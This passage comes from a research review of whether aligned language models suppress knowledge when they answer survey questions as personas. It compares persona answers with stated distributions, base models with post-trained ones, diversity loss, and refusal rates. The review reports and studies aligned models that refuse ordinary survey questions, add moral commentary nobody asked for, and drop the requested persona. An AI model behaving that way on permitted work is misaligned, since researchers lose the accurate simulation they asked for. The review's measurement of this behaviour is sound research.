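Instruction training contributes to this failure. In all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the instruction-tuned version sampled less accurately than its base model. Additional training in general doesn't seem to be the cause. Qwen2.5-Coder went through extensive further pretraining without instructions, and it sampled at least as accurately as its base model (an error of 0.168 against 0.203). The tasks were about letters and numbers, so instruction training can reduce sampling accuracy even where no values are at stake. Showing that post-training made a persona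 answer worse therefore doesn't by itself establish value enforcement.

Rewarding a model for correct answers could produce the same lack of variety. Suppose that 60% of the people who fit a description agree with a statement. A model that always predicts "agree" will be right for 60% of them, but its predictions will show everyone agreeing. A model that predicts "agree" at random 60% of the time will match the group, but it will be right for only 52% of the individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If developers reward correct predictions about individuals, they push the model towards always predicting "agree".

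In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found this tension in data that has little to do with contested values. They tested 20 models on 12 tasks, most of which use records of people playing economic games or answering a personality questionnaire. The data include 6,000 questionnaire responses and 12,685 observations from 6,279 players. For tasks that involve predicting people, the benchmark scores both how well a model predicts each person and how well its predictions, taken together, match the spread of the population.

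General-purpose models tended to understate how much people differ, even though they predicted the average more accurately. Models fine-tuned on records of human behaviour preserved more of the diversity but were often worse at predicting individuals. Huang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on more varied behavioural data can improve both diversity and individual prediction. Still, general-purpose models ordinarily give persona answers that lack variety, on personality items as well as on moral questions.

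### The gap on survey questions

In their main survey test, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 Pew questions with five-point scales. They collected persona answers by making one call per question for each of 100 personas, which each had a race, sex, age, education, income and party. They collected descriptions by asking the model once for the population's percentages. The pooled persona answers had an average error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 for the descriptions. Personas copied from the demographics of each question's respondents did no better (0.48).

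They also repeated 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each, and in 57 of them the answer never changed. A real person who heard the same question 50 times would also mostly repeat herself. But different people who share all six of a persona's attributes still disagree, and a model that gives all of them the same answer doesn't reproduce that disagreement.

Across the 100 questions, the errors in the descriptions and the errors in the persona answers were almost uncorrelated (0.008). Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its persona answers had a larger error than its descriptions (0.494 against 0.339). An evaluator can therefore learn very little about what a model knows from how badly it answers in persona.

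Small changes to the prompt recovered some of the lost accuracy. When Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, the persona error fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spacing and punctuation did almost nothing. Any added variety will lower the error of a model that always gives the same answer, so the lower error alone doesn't show that the new answers were better informed. But the differences between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to the real ones, and in two open models the pooled answers moved towards the model's own description. At least some of the knowledge was therefore available for persona answers, but access to it depended on superficial features of the prompt. I would not expect reordering the options to lift a trained block on a viewpoint.

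Asking a model to describe a group does not always work better than asking it to answer as a member. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two methods on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, giving 1,680 question-group pairs. For each pair, GPT-4o-mini either answered 20 times as a member of the group, with a justification each time, or stated the group's percentages once. The stated percentages were closer to the survey in 1,299 pairs (77.3%). In the other 381, the persona answers did at least as well. All 84 questions were political, so value enforcement could have widened the gap, but the study included no neutral topics to test this.

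### When the most likely answers differ

The errors above measure how far apart two distributions are, but they don't show whether a model's description and its persona answer favour the same option. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) call the stated percentages the model's *knowledge distribution* and the next-token probabilities its *behavior distribution*, because those probabilities determine what the model will answer. They measure *behavioral consistency*, the percentage of questions on which both distributions have the same most likely option.

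For example, a model might state that 40% of a group call family very important and 35% call it rather important. If it then assigns a next-token probability of 65% to "rather important", the question counts as inconsistent.

Liu and colleagues asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as typical respondents from 66 countries and regions. Consistency, the share of questions on which the most likely answers matched, was 64.9% for Qwen2.5-72B, 62.5% for Llama-3.1-70B and 60.5% for OLMo-3.1-32B. The answers differed on 37% of questions on average.

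Liu and colleagues' accuracy results don't support the conclusion that models have learned the right answer but give a different one on more than a third of the survey. To measure accuracy, the researchers scored how close each distribution's top option came to the survey's top option, with 1 for an exact match and less for options further away on the scale.

| Model | Top option of stated percentages | Top option of next-token probabilities |
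|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.809 | 0.799 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.791 | 0.813 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.765 | 0.748 |

The scores are nearly equal, with Llama's persona answers slightly better than its descriptions. When the two disagree, the description is apparently not much more likely to be right about the most common answer. Behavioral consistency also doesn't account for how close the options are. In the family example, moving three points from one option to the other would make the description agree with the persona answer.

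Descriptions are more accurate mainly because they spread answers across the options more as people do. In tests of six models on three other datasets, people's answers had an average normalized entropy of 0.75, where 1 is an even split. Next-token persona answers were far more concentrated, averaging 0.32, while stated percentages were slightly too even, averaging 0.85.

That evenness can make a description seem to reflect more knowledge than it does. When Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B for percentages without naming a country, only one of the 66 countries and regions matched the result more closely than Mongolia, even though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly, so an even split would have scored 0.863 for Mongolia on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with the model's 0.888. An evaluator who took that score as proof of knowledge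 could then misread a poor Mongolian persona answer as value enforcement.

Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions into one that keeps the persona answer's top option and most of the description's shape. Across six models, the mixture raised average behavioral consistency from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised average error from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture may be useful to someone who wants a single summary of a model, but it is counterproductive for finding the cause of a failure because it blends the two results that the evaluator needs to compare.

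They don't report consistency separately for charged and neutral topics, so we can learn little about values from 63% consistency over the whole survey. If a model were consistent on 65% of neutral questions and 30% of comparable charged ones, it would have a problem specific to charged topics.

### Books as a nearly neutral test

Meister and colleagues collected a dataset on which values should matter much less. They asked 346 people to read summaries of 26 books each, drawn from 235 that the *New York Times* had recommended over two decades, and to rate how likely they were to read each book on a four-point scale. Models had to reproduce the ratings of Democrats, Republicans, men and women. Some of the books are political, such as Barack Obama's memoir, but developers are unlikely to train a model to hide which party's supporters want to read a book.

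The table compares the results with those on 100 contentious Pew questions. Each error is a total variation distance, measured using prompts that named the group but gave no example answers. "Simulated" means that the model gave 30 answers in one reply.

| Model | Pew, described | Pew, simulated | Pew gap | Books, described | Books, simulated | Books gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.292 | 0.317 | 0.025 | 0.239 | 0.226 | −0.013 |
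| GPT-4 | 0.181 | 0.238 | 0.057 | 0.248 | 0.264 | 0.016 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.222 | 0.284 | 0.062 | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.058 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.226 | 0.316 | 0.090 | 0.257 | 0.359 | 0.102 |
| Claude Opus | 0.238 | 0.282 | 0.044 | 0.285 | 0.483 | 0.198 |

Claude Opus had by far the largest gap in the table, 0.198 on books. If an evaluator had found the same gap on questions about abortion, it would have looked like strong evidence that training was suppressing the model's knowledge. GPT-3.5 Turbo simulated readers slightly better than it described them on books, the reverse of the usual pattern. Llama and Claude Haiku had similar gaps on both sets of questions.

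With the books, the models had trouble with description as well as simulation. All five described readers less accurately than an even split, which had an error of 0.223. They seem to have had little information about who wants to read what. The human data are also noisy, because only about 18 people in each group rated each book. I estimate that even a perfect description of the wider group would differ from those ratings by about 0.16 on average. That noise inflates both the described and simulated errors, so it can't easily explain a gap between them as large as Claude Opus's.

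The six models in *Speak vs. Know* had trouble with the same books. The scores Liu and colleagues published imply next-token persona errors of 0.53 to 0.70 on books and 0.34 to 0.55 on the Pew questions. Every model had a larger error on books, probably because readers' ratings are more evenly divided than the Pew answers. A neutral topic can therefore produce a larger persona error than a political one, as it does here, without values playing a role.

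In the book data, the models overestimated how likely Democrats were to read a book. Averaged over the five models, simulated Democrats were "very likely" to read a book 25% of the time, against 12% for real Democrats, and "very unlikely" to read one 13% of the time, against 33%. People whom Meister and colleagues asked to estimate the same ratings made a similar but smaller mistake, so an ordinary stereotype explains the error better than training that made the models flatter Democrats.

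### Simulated citizens and a real panel

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether personas could stand in for the South Korean public, first in a survey and then in a discussion. They gave six recent models 640 Korean personas and eight questions about environmental policy and the country's low birth rate. Each question had two options; one asked whether environmental policy should rely on stronger penalties or start with voluntary efforts. The real answers came from two national surveys, with 3,008 and 2,800 respondents.

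Safety training probably doesn't target most of these political questions, but the personas still did badly on them. The table shows the percentage choosing the first option on six of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-6-sol.

| Question | No persona | Full personas | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties or voluntary efforts | 18 | 43 | 54 |
| Climate strategy | 1 | 97 | 70 |
| Climate technology | 100 | 12 | 51 |
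| Work and family | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Economic support | 0 | 11 | 56 |
| Housing | 49 | 98 | 53 |

Across all eight questions, the personas' answers differed from the survey by an average of 31 points. The other models' gaps were between 23 and 31 points. If training had only pulled the answers towards the model's default, the personas should have stayed close to the "no persona" column. They did on work and family, but on climate strategy the answers went from one extreme without a persona to the other extreme with one, and the public was in between. That looks more like a model choosing the answer that seems most typical of a Korean and giving it for nearly every persona.

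The personas also often got the differences between groups wrong. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between demographic groups, such as older and younger people. GPT-6-sol's personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in the other 10. Under the original survey format, two personas with the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real respondents.

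Letting the personas talk to each other didn't make them more like the public. Jang and colleagues had groups of six personas, split evenly on a question, discuss it for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed their position, and on six of seven questions the even split turned into a clear majority. In five of the six models, the groups ended up in nearly the same place in a control condition where each persona saw only its own earlier contributions, so persuasion probably wasn't the main cause of the shift in those models. Restating a persona's starting position in one line sharply reduced the changes.

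If a persona abandons an unpopular opinion during a long conversation, that by itself is weak evidence that the model's trained values caused the change, because personas also drift on ordinary policy questions when nobody argues against them.

The last test used a deliberative poll that South Korea held in 2017 on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In a deliberative poll, a panel of citizens answers a survey, learns about and discusses the issue, and answers again. Jang and colleagues built agents from the first-survey records of 498 real respondents and ran the same protocol with them. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed between surveys, so more realistic profiles didn't solve the problem.

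Without the same model's description of the survey, persona errors like these don't show whether it lacks knowledge of Korean opinion or fails to use it. Simulating the panel requires knowing how opinion was spread among its members, so it wouldn't be enough for the model to know which side won a famous poll, a single fact it could have memorised from news reports.

### When a gap does point to values

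An evaluator has to compare a model's gap on a charged topic with the same model's gap on a neutral one. Neutral gaps vary between models; in Meister and colleagues' data, the gap on books ranged from −0.013 to 0.198. The evaluator also has to measure the persona answers the same way on both sets of questions, because switching from sampled answers to next-token probabilities can by itself create a large difference.

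The gap between how a model describes a group's opinions and how it answers as a member of that group is evidence of value enforcement only to the extent that the gap is larger on charged questions than on comparable neutral ones. The double difference estimates this excess.

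## What does comparing a model before and after alignment training show?

Alignment training may not be the cause of a gap that is larger on charged questions than on neutral ones, since the model could have been bad at imitating people on those topics before that training. If the developer has released both the base model and the post-trained version, an evaluator can check by giving them the same questions.

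Suppose a base model continues an interview with a Libyan by generating the answer that homosexuality is never justifiable, which is the view of most Libyans, and the post-trained version generates the answer that it is acceptable. The post-trained model started with any knowledge of Libya that the base model had gained in pretraining. If the base model's answer reflected that knowledge, something in post-training changed the answer.

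The base model might also have been right by luck. Pretraining text contains a lot of hostility, and a base model that condemned homosexuality whichever country it was answering for would get Libya right without knowing anything about it. Asking the same question about another group would reveal this. On questions that divide people, the base model should also have to match the population better than an even split would, because base models tend to spread their answers widely anyway.

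A wrong answer from the base model is harder to interpret. Base models continue text and often don't follow instructions, so a poorly chosen prompt can hide what they know. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) ended their prompts with a half-written line of code for the model to complete. When they used plainer endings, the probability that base models assigned to valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10%.

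### What else post-training changes

Evaluators usually give the base model a text to continue and the post-trained model an instruction in chat format, so a difference between their answers could come from the prompts. Shapira and colleagues tested this by having 120 pairs of models predict 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. With each model in its usual format, the base model's predictions correlated better with the human decisions in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model's in 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format, so format doesn't explain the whole difference.

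Post-training could also erase knowledge instead of blocking it. Shapira and colleagues argue against general forgetting because their post-trained models won 57 to 14 on single-round games and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. General forgetting should have hurt performance on those tasks too, but the models could still have lost particular facts.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses by counting the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it. They subtracted the number expected from guessing, because two models that guess at random on two-option questions will appear to "forget" 25% of them. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall. Forgetting was highest in the culture and general knowledge categories, which are probably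 the closest to knowledge of a population's opinions. Harmon and colleagues caution that a lost answer may still be in the model but harder to draw out.

The scores Hu and colleagues published for the OLMo-2 models include a case where a lost ability came back. A score of 0 is as good as predicting an even split, and 100 is perfect.

| OLMo-2 size (parameters) | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Final model |
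|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| 13 billion | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| 32 billion | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

The 13-billion model lost 34 points during supervised fine-tuning and regained 30 during preference optimization. Preference optimization is unlikely to have retaught it survey results, so the model probably kept most of that knowledge after fine-tuning but became bad at stating it. An evaluator who tested only the supervised fine-tuned version might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

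An accurate description from the post-trained model is more direct evidence that the knowledge survived.

An evaluator looking for trained values should also start the comparison from the base model, before any fine-tuning. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's positions on value questions and that preference optimization with widely used datasets changes them little. Comparing a fine-tuned model with the final one could therefore miss most of the value training.

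### Three pairs of models on economic questions

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B, Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3-32B on the 59 Pew survey questions on economics. One of the seven test conditions named no group, and the others named Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, people with upper incomes and Protestants.

The researchers got persona answers from a base model by giving it the start of an interview in which the participant had just said "I am a Democrat". The model continued the interview with a reply to the survey question. They told the post-trained models to simulate a participant with that attribute. Each model wrote 100 replies per question without seeing the answer options. Another language model then matched the replies to Pew's options, and it agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample of 200. For descriptions,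 the researchers had both the base and post-trained models give percentages.

The table shows total variation distance from the survey, averaged over the seven conditions. The post-trained 32B model is from the later Olmo 3.1 release.

| Model pair | Persona error, base | Persona error, post-trained | Description error, base | Description error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
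| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

All three base models gave better persona answers than their post-trained versions, although post-training mostly improved descriptions. Most of the gap between persona answers and descriptions seems to have appeared during post-training. In Olmo-3-32B, the gap was 0.051 before post-training and 0.242 after.

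The persona errors alone don't show that the base models knew much about American opinion, since the base version of Olmo-3-32B was no more accurate than an even split (0.271). More convincingly, the base models beat an even split in 20 of 21 combinations of model and condition on Wasserstein distance, which gives credit for landing near the right option, and they reproduced some of the real differences between groups.

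Grief-Albert and colleagues measured those differences as the distance between each pair of groups' answers, in the survey and in each model. The rank correlation between the survey distances and the model's was 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained ones. Base models typically shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size, and post-trained models roughly doubled them.

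If post-training had only pulled every persona towards the same approved answer, the groups should have become more alike. Exaggerated differences look more like stereotyping, which is how Grief-Albert and colleagues interpret them, but a lack of variety in the replies could also produce them. If one group splits 60 to 40 and another 40 to 60, they are 0.20 apart, but a model that always gives each group's majority answer puts them 1.00 apart. By one measure of shared wording, the post-trained models' replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' replies, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

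In all three pairs, post-training increased the persona error more for very conservative people than for very liberal people (by 0.313 and 0.127 in Qwen3-14B). This could be a sign of training towards liberal positions, but it could also arise because very conservative respondents spread their answers more evenly. An even split across the answers had an error of 0.235 for them and 0.343 for very liberal respondents. A model that keeps repeating one answer will lose more accuracy on the more divided group, whatever the model's political leaning.

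Safety training rarely targets economic questions, so these results are weak evidence for or against value enforcement. A similar loss on questions about homosexuality wouldn't by itself point to value enforcement, but enforcement could still be common on topics the researchers didn't test.

### Less variety, even without values at stake

Other researchers have found the same loss of variety in tasks unrelated to surveys. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training. They collected 16 replies to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories, and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The finished Instruct model kept 34% of the base model's diversity, and the Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, kept 38%. Versions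 trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93% on average.

The Think model lost 62% of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, where its training examples came from only two other models. The Instruct model lost 38% at that stage and another 23% in preference optimization. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the range of the training data affects when and how sharply diversity falls. Stopping the Think model from writing out its reasoning didn't restore its diversity.

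On a set of school mathematics problems, the 16 replies had about as much variety as 1.3 completely different ones. Some of the variety was lost because the model made fewer mistakes, since the Think model solved 93% of the problems per attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. An opinion question has no mistakes to remove, so losing variety makes the replies represent the population less accurately.

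The Think model's diversity fell by 78% on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics. This drop was larger than its average, as we would expect from value enforcement. But Karouzos and colleagues attribute the drop to the two source models, which couldn't supply the range of views those prompts need.

*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) used ten open models to simulate groups of people. One task was to pick the colour that goes best with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". Versions trained on preferences mostly showed as much variety as their counterparts without that training, or less, and no model matched the variety among real people. Variety again fell although no values were at stake.

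Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning helped on questions where people agreed and did harm on the most divided ones. Between those extremes, its benefit fell almost linearly as disagreement increased (a correlation of −0.942).

They also estimated how much of the effect came from reduced variety. Instruction tuning raised scores by an average of 4.72 points. Using a statistical model, they divided this into a gain of 6.46 points, probably from following instructions better, and a loss of 1.74 points from less varied answers. These figures are sensitive to how they measured the answers. They read the base models' internal probabilities but asked the tuned models for percentages. When they read the tuned models' internal probabilities instead, every one they tested scored much worse, often far below what an even split would score. If they had used the same method for both versions,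 the average gain might have been a loss.

Additional training can improve simulation without this loss of variety. Llama-3.1-70B scored 1.21 as a base model and 16.56 after general instruction tuning. Centaur, a version that other researchers trained on records of psychology experiments, scored 8.54. The instruction-tuned version did best where people agreed, while Centaur did better the more they disagreed.

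### When the prompt states the attitude

In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) compared aligned and unaligned versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral. Each prompt gave the persona a trait and an attitude, so the model needed no knowledge of a population. For example, a model playing a Christian who dislikes atheists had to complete the sentence "When asked my opinion on atheist people I reply:". They used 450 combinations of trait, target group and attitude (like, dislike or neither), and GPT-4o classified the replies.

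Given the same prompt, the aligned models included moral commentary in about 40% of replies, compared with about 1% for the base models. The aligned models also replied as an AI assistant in two-thirds of cases when asked only to complete the sentence, and in almost a quarter when told not to reply that way. They refused more often when given added instructions, at up to ten times the base models' rate of 2%.

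Even with the stricter instructions, the base models gave an opinion that matched the stated attitude almost 80% of the time, and the aligned models did so nearly 20 percentage points less often. About a third of the base models' replies were negative about the group, as the prompts called for, compared with 9% of the aligned models' replies. The gap in matching was largest when the persona disliked the group. It was much smaller when the persona liked the group, and the aligned models did slightly better when the persona was neutral.

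This is better evidence of value enforcement than any from the economic questions. Ignorance can't explain the failures, because the prompt supplies the attitude. If the assistant intruded on every persona, it should also have spoiled the friendly ones. When Lyman and colleagues asked the same personas about cargo shorts, the differences were much smaller, and the aligned models were slightly more likely to give an opinion.

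But the losses weren't concentrated in topics usually considered sensitive. The aligned and base models hardly differed in giving an opinion when the groups were political parties. Some of the largest differences were for people with a particular favourite colour, which the researchers had included as a harmless control. Perhaps training discourages models from disparaging people for almost any trait but makes an exception for politics. If so, an evaluator who used favourite colours as the neutral topic would underestimate value enforcement, because a question on a trivial topic can still be charged if the answer disparages people.

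In a second study, Lyman and colleagues gave the models the backgrounds of 1,322 real Americans and asked for four words describing each party's supporters, the same task Argyle and colleagues had given GPT-3. Hardly any model refused. The aligned models used more positive, less negative and less extreme words than the base models. They overcorrected the tone, going from more negative than the human answers to more positive. People and base models described Republicans more harshly than Democrats, but this difference was much smaller in the aligned models. Alignment did bring some answers closer to the human ones in how often the words referred to social groups. Alignment training can therefore change the tone of answers even when models rarely refuse, and counting refusals would not detect that change.

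### Three explanations and how to separate them

If a model's persona answers get worse after post-training, the cause could be reduced variety, an assistant character, value enforcement, or all three.

If *reduced variety* is the cause, the post-trained model should mostly repeat the base model's most common answer. The loss should be larger on questions that divide people more, and it should be the same on charged and neutral questions that divide people equally. The economic results broadly fit these predictions.

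The *assistant character* explanation comes from the persona selection model, a theory by researchers at Anthropic that post-training narrows the many characters a base model can imitate down to one helpful assistant. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model asked to answer as a Democrat may be imitating an assistant who is imitating a Democrat. If so, accuracy would also fall on every kind of topic, but different personas should share the assistant's habits, such as politeness and unrequested commentary. The loss of accuracy should shrink when the prompt makes the assistant less prominent, as the commentary shrank when Lyman and colleagues told the models to leave it out.

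Giving both versions the same interview transcript would be a useful but not decisive test of this explanation, because the assistant persona might persist without the chat format. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the base models kept their advantage in plain text. Grief-Albert and colleagues think that distinguishing the assistant persona from a simple loss of variety would require finding the training stage where variety disappears and checking whether different personas pass through the same internal representations.

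If *value enforcement* is the cause, the loss should occur only on charged questions, or at least be much larger on them. Among charged questions, it should appear where the group's answer conflicts with the trained values and be small where the two agree. The model's answers should also move towards the trained position, even if the base model rarely gave that answer.

A formula that Shapira and colleagues cite for one common form of reinforcement learning shows how this can happen without erasing anything. Training of this kind rewards good answers and penalizes the model for moving too far from where it started. The ideal result is

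new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Say the base model gives condemnation a probability of 85% and acceptance 15%, and the reward for acceptance is higher by 3β. Training then multiplies the odds of acceptance by e³, or about 20, and acceptance rises to 78%. The original 85/15 split is still one of the factors that determine the new probabilities, but the answer has reversed. Reduced variety alone would have moved condemnation from 85% towards 100%.

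An evaluator can subtract the rise in error on neutral questions from the rise on charged ones. In Olmo-3-32B, persona error rose by 0.153 on economics. If it rose by 0.15 on charged questions that divided people to the same degree, there would be no additional error to attribute to values. If it rose by 0.35, about 0.20 would need another explanation. Value enforcement would be the most likely one if the base model had answered the charged questions well and the post-trained model could still describe the group accurately. Neither Grief-Albert and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues compared the rise in error on matched charged and neutral questions.

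### Models without a public base version

Grief-Albert and colleagues point out that developers don't release the base versions of frontier models, so outside evaluators can't run this test on those models. All 120 pairs that Shapira and colleagues studied had publicly available weights.

The answer for frontier models is hard to predict from smaller ones. In the bargaining games, the base models' median advantage in correlation grew from 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In Hu and colleagues' scores, instruction tuning hurt several small models and helped most of the larger ones. These studies measured different abilities, and neither trend has to continue in larger models.

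A developer could run the comparison on its own checkpoints and publish the errors for charged and neutral questions without releasing the base model. Until a developer does this, outside evaluators have to look for the cause in the post-trained model's answers.

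## What can refusals and internal probabilities reveal?

Refusals are the easiest of those answers to connect with training, but they don't show what the model would otherwise have answered. Zahraei and colleagues tried to recover that answer by reading the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers as it starts to refuse. These probabilities were slightly closer to survey results than the answers that models gave willingly. The researchers concluded that training can block accurate knowledge without erasing it, which they call an *alignment veto*.

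They tested 26 models on questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The models included OLMo at four stages of training, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and several built for Arabic. The human answers came from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, a face-to-face survey in Arab countries. Their main results concern the 29 of 864 questions that they classed as sensitive. For these questions, they compared persona answers with answers in a third-person framing, where the model is asked how an average person from the country would answer.

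### What a refusal rate shows

Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions when answering in persona, but about half of those refusals would probably have happened on any topic. Only the 11.5-point excess over the refusal rate on benign questions, called the safety tax, is possible evidence of value enforcement. The excess was as high as 37.6 points, but GPT-5 refused sensitive questions 2.9 points less often than benign ones. The excess didn't consistently rise or fall with model size.

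The topic seems to have triggered more of these refusals than the persona did. Averaged over all 26 models, the refusal rate on sensitive questions was 21.8% when no country was named and 24.1% when the models answered in persona.

Refusals are also hard to count. Zahraei and colleagues labelled them with a list of stock phrases and a small language model, then had three people check 500 of the labels. In that sample, 27.2% of the replies did contain an answer. Some models said they had no survey data but gave a number, some dropped the persona and answered as an AI assistant, and some declined to give an opinion but offered a hypothetical value. Correcting for such cases lowered the average excess across all 26 models from 7.3 to 6.2 points. For FANAR-1.9B, a small Arabic model, it fell from 20.5 to 1.9. An evaluator who had tested only that model could have mistaken a labelling error for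 value enforcement.

Even a genuine refusal may have little to do with the opinion in question. In the abortion survey used for *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the only model that refused outright, for 8% to 10% of 627 personas in each run. It refused at least once for 21 of the 35 personas aged 15 to 18. Caution about minors could explain this better than a trained view of abortion. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that refusals under persona prompts depended mainly on the model. Many models refuse too rarely to provide this kind of evidence.

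Models also refuse when developers would presumably welcome the population's answer. Egyptians rated terrorism as almost never justifiable, with an average of 1.1 on a ten-point scale, yet the final version of OLMo-32B declined to answer the question as an Egyptian. Nearly every instruction-tuned model refused some questions about whether violence, terrorism or homosexuality is justifiable. Pairing a question with one on which the population and developers presumably agree can detect this general avoidance.

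### Reading the answer behind a refusal

Zahraei and colleagues score an answer by its distance from the survey average, relative to the length of the scale:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| ÷ (highest option − lowest option)

A perfect match scores 1, and an answer at the opposite end of the scale scores 0. For an average Libyan on homosexuality, the answer was 1 and the survey average was 1.1, so the score is 1 − 0.1/9, or 0.99.

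A refusal provides no number to put into this formula, so Zahraei and colleagues calculate one from the next-token probabilities. One of their questions asks how much people trust members of another religion, from 1 (completely) to 4 (not at all), and Tunisians averaged 2.9. Suppose a model that should answer as a Tunisian begins its reply with "I", the first word of a refusal. With invented probabilities, the calculation goes like this:

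1. Read the probabilities for the first token. "I" has 94%, the digits 1 to 4 have 0.2%, 1%, 2% and 0.8%, and all other tokens share the remaining 2%.
2. Keep only the digits, which add up to 4%.
3. Divide each digit's probability by that total, which gives 5%, 25%, 50% and 20%. This is the *forced-choice distribution*, the model's answer if it could only reply with one of the options.
4. Take the average: 0.05 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.50 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 = 2.85.
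5. Score it against the survey: 1 − 0.05/3 = 0.98.

A model's average answer can match the survey's even when its distribution of answers doesn't. A model that put 37% on "completely" and 63% on "not at all" would have an average of 2.89 and score even higher, although it would put no Tunisians in between. An even split has an average of 2.5 and would still score 0.87. Zahraei and colleagues therefore also compare the whole forced-choice distribution with the survey's, using total variation distance and two other measures.

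The calculation requires the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) warns that many providers return only the most likely tokens, so some answer options may have no recorded probability. This is a particular problem when the model refuses, because all the digits are then unlikely. Each option must also start with a different token. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, "1" and "10" start with the same token, so the calculation can't distinguish the two ends of a ten-point scale.

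### The case for blocked knowledge

On sensitive questions, the average accuracy was 0.718 where models refused and 0.690 where they answered. The full distributions were also closer to the survey where models refused, with a total variation distance of 0.459, compared with 0.504 where they answered. The other two measures showed the same pattern.

Zahraei and colleagues then tested a prediction that if the third-person framing gets around a block, models should give the accurate answers that had been blocked, and the questions they still refuse should be the ones they know less about. The results matched this prediction. In persona, the distributions behind refusals were closer to the survey than those behind answers, but in the third person they were further away. This reversal occurred only on sensitive questions, so the framing didn't simply affect all the probabilities in the same way.

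The training stages of OLMo-32B provide another kind of evidence. The table shows its persona answers to the sensitive questions.

| Stage | Refusal rate | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.205 | 0.477 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.093 | 0.599 |
| After preference optimization | 0.186 | 0.670 |
| Final model | 0.357 | 0.667 |

Between fine-tuning and the final model, refusals nearly quadrupled while the accuracy of the remaining answers rose. If later training had erased knowledge of these countries, accuracy should have fallen. But a model can appear more accurate by refusing the questions it would have got wrong. Zahraei and colleagues checked for this in the smaller OLMo-7B, using only cases that all four versions answered. Accuracy still rose, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after preference optimization. This shows that the model kept its knowledge on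 questions it answered, but it may have lost knowledge on those it refused.

The base model had a refusal rate of 0.205 despite having no safety training, but many of its apparent refusals were probably failures to produce a usable answer. Such failures would inflate its refusal rate on any topic, so an evaluator should compare stages by how much more often each one refuses charged questions than other questions.

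Zahraei and colleagues then sorted the 29 sensitive questions by how often instruction-tuned models refused them and how accurate the models were when they answered. They classed 11 questions as suppression, because models often refused them but were accurate when they answered. They classed nine as representational bias, because models rarely refused them but answered inaccurately, and the remaining nine as well aligned.

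| Topic (number of questions) | Accuracy of the answers given | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Violence in the home (3) | 0.84 | 27% |
| Other topics (4) | 0.79 | 35% |
| Tolerance of racial and ethnic groups (3) | 0.69 | 7% |
| Tolerance of other religions (6) | 0.67 | 21% |
| LGBTQ+ people (3) | 0.58 | 42% |
| Equality of men and women (8) | 0.58 | 22% |
| Social stigma (2) | 0.48 | 12% |

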